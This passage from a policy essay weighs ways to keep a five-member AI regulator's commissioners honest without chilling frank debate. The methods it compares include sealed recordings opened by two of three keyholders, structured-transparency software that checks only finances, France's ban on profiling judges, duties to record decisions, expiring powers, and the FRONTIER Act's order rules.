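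A president who can reappoint commissioners can use published votes to decide whom to keep. Evidence from the Swiss upper house suggests giving commissioners a single long term, because retiring members there did not change how they voted when their votes became easy to check.

The easiest way to abuse this arrangement is to publish reasons that lawyers wrote after the decision. Releasing the recording later helps readers compare the official reasons with the real ones, but only if nobody extends the delay when the recording is embarrassing. The law should set the release date so that the commission cannot change it.

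### An unrecorded first round

A commission could instead do as the Bank of England does and hold an unrecorded meeting to explore the evidence, then a recorded one where members explain their decisions. In the first meeting, Ruth could say she thinks the staff's test was poor, hear their reply and change her mind without anyone later quoting her first opinion.

There is little evidence for this design, because nobody can test the Bank's arrangement and the Administrative Conference's trial of private meetings never took place.

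The weakness of this arrangement is that members can settle everything in the first meeting, while the recorder is off. The recorded meeting then becomes a reading of prepared statements, and there is no record of how Paul persuaded the others. To limit this, the commission can require staff to submit their evidence in writing beforehand, so that the facts are on file even if the argument is not. It can also forbid members to rely on any fact in the first meeting that they do not repeat in the second. Neither rule stops Paul from misrepresenting his motives, which he could also do in a recorded meeting.

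### Access for inspectors and courts

A third possibility is to record everything but seal the records, so that only an inspector or a judge with good reason can open them. The Supreme Court used this method in the Watergate case when it ordered President Nixon to give the tapes to the trial judge, who would listen in private, pass on what was relevant and return the rest. The Sunshine Act also lets a judge privately examine the record of a closed meeting when someone sues.

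Researchers filmed juries in Arizona, and the recordings suggest that people speak fairly freely on camera if the only viewers have no power over them. Inspectors do have power, but if they look for specified misconduct, Ruth has little to fear when an inspector hears her criticise a test. An inspector with technical training would also be close to the well-informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

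But an inspector can become a political tool, or lose the job for refusing to be one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe a recursive oversight problem, in which every overseer is another well-informed party who could misuse what they learn. They also describe a copy problem, in which people who receive information can usually do what they like with it. Even if a recording is locked, a later government may unlock it.

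Splitting the key among several people helps. Suppose each keyholder decides independently, with a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one.

| Who must agree to open the recording | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two keyholders | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three keyholders | 2.8% | 2.8% |

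Requiring two of three keyholders to agree is much safer than trusting one person, and it blocks far fewer proper requests than requiring both of two. The figures depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. If the same president appoints all three, the arrangement may be little better than a single key, so the governing party, the opposition and the courts could each choose one. Encryption can enforce the rule by preventing any keyholder from opening the file alone, even under orders.

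### Software that answers one question

An inspector who opens a recording to look for a bribe will hear everything else in it. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Their example is a driving licence, which shows a doorman your address when he only needs your age. Bomb-sniffing dogs avoid the problem because a dog can signal that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

Trask and colleagues argue for structured transparency. An information system achieves this to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. At an AI regulator, for example, software could check commissioners' records for a short list of offences, such as an undeclared payment from a developer, and report to an inspector only whether it found one.

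Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which apply to the regulator as follows.

- *Input privacy* keeps the records hidden from whoever runs the software.
- *Output privacy* prevents people from working backwards from the answers to the records.
- *Input verification* shows that the records are genuine, for example through a digital signature that a bank adds to each statement.
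- *Output verification* shows that the software ran the agreed test and not some other one.
- *Flow governance* determines who may change the test.

Output privacy is hard to achieve for a body with only five members. Suppose the inspector may ask any yes-or-no question. "Did Ruth want to release the model?" reveals one commissioner's position, and four similar questions reveal the rest. A method called differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from statistics, but it works by hiding that person among many others, and five people are too few. The regulator therefore needs a fixed list of questions about offences and a rule against adding questions about opinions.

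The technology also has limits. Several kinds of encryption let a computer work on data it cannot read, but Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that one of the main kinds needed heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and running a large language model is a complex one. The regulator would more likely use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs a program hidden from the computer's operator, which requires trusting the chip's maker.

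No experiment shows how officials behave when monitored by software that is supposed to detect bribes and ignore everything else. Trask and colleagues illustrate their idea with medical research, electricity meters and credit scores, where the aim is to protect data rather than to encourage frank speech. Commissioners might not believe a promise that the software ignores the rest of what they say.

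The software would be better used to check officials' money and contacts than their conversations. Paul is unlikely to mention his job offer in a recorded meeting, so scanning the transcript would catch few people like him and might frighten people like Ruth. Checking payments, company directorships and meetings with developers is more likely to catch people like Paul, and it also helps Ruth. If such checks removed 80% of corrupt commissioners, outsiders who saw her vote for release would put the chance that she was corrupt at about 4%, instead of 18%. Close monitoring of money could therefore make it safer for officials to disagree about policy.

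The easiest way to abuse the software would be to expand its list of offences. A government could add "leaking" and then "disloyalty" without changing anything else, and the encryption would hide the new searches too. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are morally neutral and that people must always ask whom an information flow is ideal for. The list should be public, and changing it should require at least as much agreement as opening a recording.

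Someone could also tamper with the software so that it overlooks evidence against a favoured commissioner, a small-scale version of the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about. The inspector can test for this by planting invented evidence against each commissioner in turn and counting how often the software finds it.

### Limits on analysis

France instead restricted what people may do with records that are already public. A 2016 law provided for courts to put their rulings online. That year Michaël Benesty, a lawyer, helped publish figures showing how often individual administrative judges had rejected appeals against deportation, and the rates differed widely. In March 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work.

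The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban. It feared that profiles of judges would let litigants pressure them or choose a court based on who sat there. An AI regulator faces the same danger. A developer awaiting approval for a model would pay for a profile that predicted which argument would persuade Ruth.

But the ban protects biased judges as well as independent ones. If one judge rejects almost every asylum seeker and a colleague accepts most of them, the public has a strong interest in knowing. The ban also does little to stop people from profiling judges privately or in another country, so the best-funded litigants may still have profiles while journalists and academics do not.

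The United States probably could not copy it, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of records showing what individual doctors prescribed. A government can more easily restrict itself. A law could bar the president's staff from scoring commissioners by their remarks, or bar managers from using AI analysis of internal messages to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Such rules would target the people whom evidence from Vietnam suggests officials should fear most, and would leave journalists free to study the records.

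A rule against using AI profiles to dismiss staff is hard to enforce, since a manager can read a profile and give another reason for the dismissal. It would work better if software logged every search of staff messages and if dismissed employees could obtain the entries about themselves.

### A duty to record decisions

Most of these rules work only if a record exists. The British coalition negotiators of 2010 kept note-takers out of the room, and ministers later deleted their messages. A duty to record requires officials to write down what they decided, who decided it, which options they rejected and why. New Zealand's Public Records Act of 2005 requires public offices to create full and accurate records. In the United States, a 2014 law requires federal officials who use a private messaging account for government business to copy the messages to an official account within 20 days.

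A duty to give written reasons does little to reduce candour because officials have to explain their decision but not disclose the discussion behind it. It may even protect them. Ruth can attach a signed dissent that later proves she raised a problem, which would appeal to the British civil servants who feared having no record. But officials can write misleading reasons, and the duty cannot stop commissioners from settling matters by phone and then inventing an explanation.

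AI makes the duty to keep notes of meetings easier to enforce without anyone reading the notes. If the commissioners' diaries show 240 meetings on pending cases and the files hold notes of 180, software can list the 60 without notes, and an inspector can ask about ten chosen at random. The gaps may have innocent explanations, since many meetings decide nothing.

One of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, contained a duty of this kind in its July 2026 version, which its sponsor has since revised. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only by an order that stated its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Congress would receive every order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The U.S.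 House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also required the new regulator to review every two years whether to raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, and to publish its conclusion and the basis for it.

These rules make decisions and reasons public, but not discussion. The bill put one Under Secretary in charge of the regulator instead of a commission, so the Sunshine Act would not require it to hold open meetings. Freedom of information law would still apply to its files, but PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, reports that the bill exempted safety assessments the regulator received from outside experts. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law.

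Some secrecy about these assessments is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But they are the main evidence for judging whether the regulator was right. A better rule would require their release after a fixed period, when other models can do the same things and the details are no longer dangerous.

### Powers that expire

An expiry date ends a monitoring power automatically unless the legislature votes to renew it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the power, whereas normally opponents would have to win one to repeal it. The date also gives researchers a deadline for finding out whether the power did any good.

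Expiry dates are slow to end a government power. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records in terrorism and espionage cases, was due to expire in December 2005, but Congress renewed it several times and let it lapse only in March 2020. Even then, investigators could keep using it in cases they had already opened. Legislators who fear being blamed for the next attack will usually vote to renew, and a legislature that renews everything by habit gains little from having to vote.

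Orders under the FRONTIER Act would have expired much sooner, after 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one. The Secretary could have renewed a final order only by making a fresh finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring new evidence is a better safeguard than requiring another vote, because it is harder to satisfy out of habit. A legislature could do the same for monitoring, for example by renewing a system only if an independent auditor reports how many offences the system found, how many innocent people it flagged and what it cost.

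If a regulator records every staff conversation for three years and then loses the authority to do so, it still has the recordings. A rule that sets an expiry date for AI monitoring should therefore also require the agency to delete the material, except evidence in open cases, and let the keyholders check that it has done so.

### Combining the rules for the regulator

None of these rules deals with both Ruth and Paul on its own, but several can be combined. The table shows one combination for the five-member regulator.

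| Material | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, written reasons and dissents | Everyone, without details that would help an attacker | The day of the decision |
| First, exploratory meeting | Nobody outside, but the commission publishes a short summary | Summary within five days |
| Recording of the decision meeting | Everyone | After five years |
| The same recording, if there is evidence of an offence | An inspector, if two of three keyholders agree | At any time |
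| Commissioners' finances and contacts with developers | Checking software, then the inspector if it finds a listed offence | Continuously |
| Incidents, and new tests of blocked models | Everyone | Every year |
| Audit of the checking software | The legislature, before it votes on renewal | Every three years |

The hardest choice is whether to record the first meeting. A locked recording would help historians, and it would help to convict Paul if he pressed his colleagues dishonestly. But Ruth would have to trust every future government to respect the lock. Under the combined rules, the meeting is not recorded, because evidence against Paul is more likely to be in his bank account or diary than in what he says about the test. Recording would make sense for a body whose members had already shown that they could not be trusted.

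Monitoring would still miss Paul if the developer made its promise in person, wrote nothing down and hired him only after he left office. More monitoring would not help much. A rule barring former commissioners from working for AI developers for several years would make the promise worth far less, and enforcing it would not require listening to anyone's conversations.
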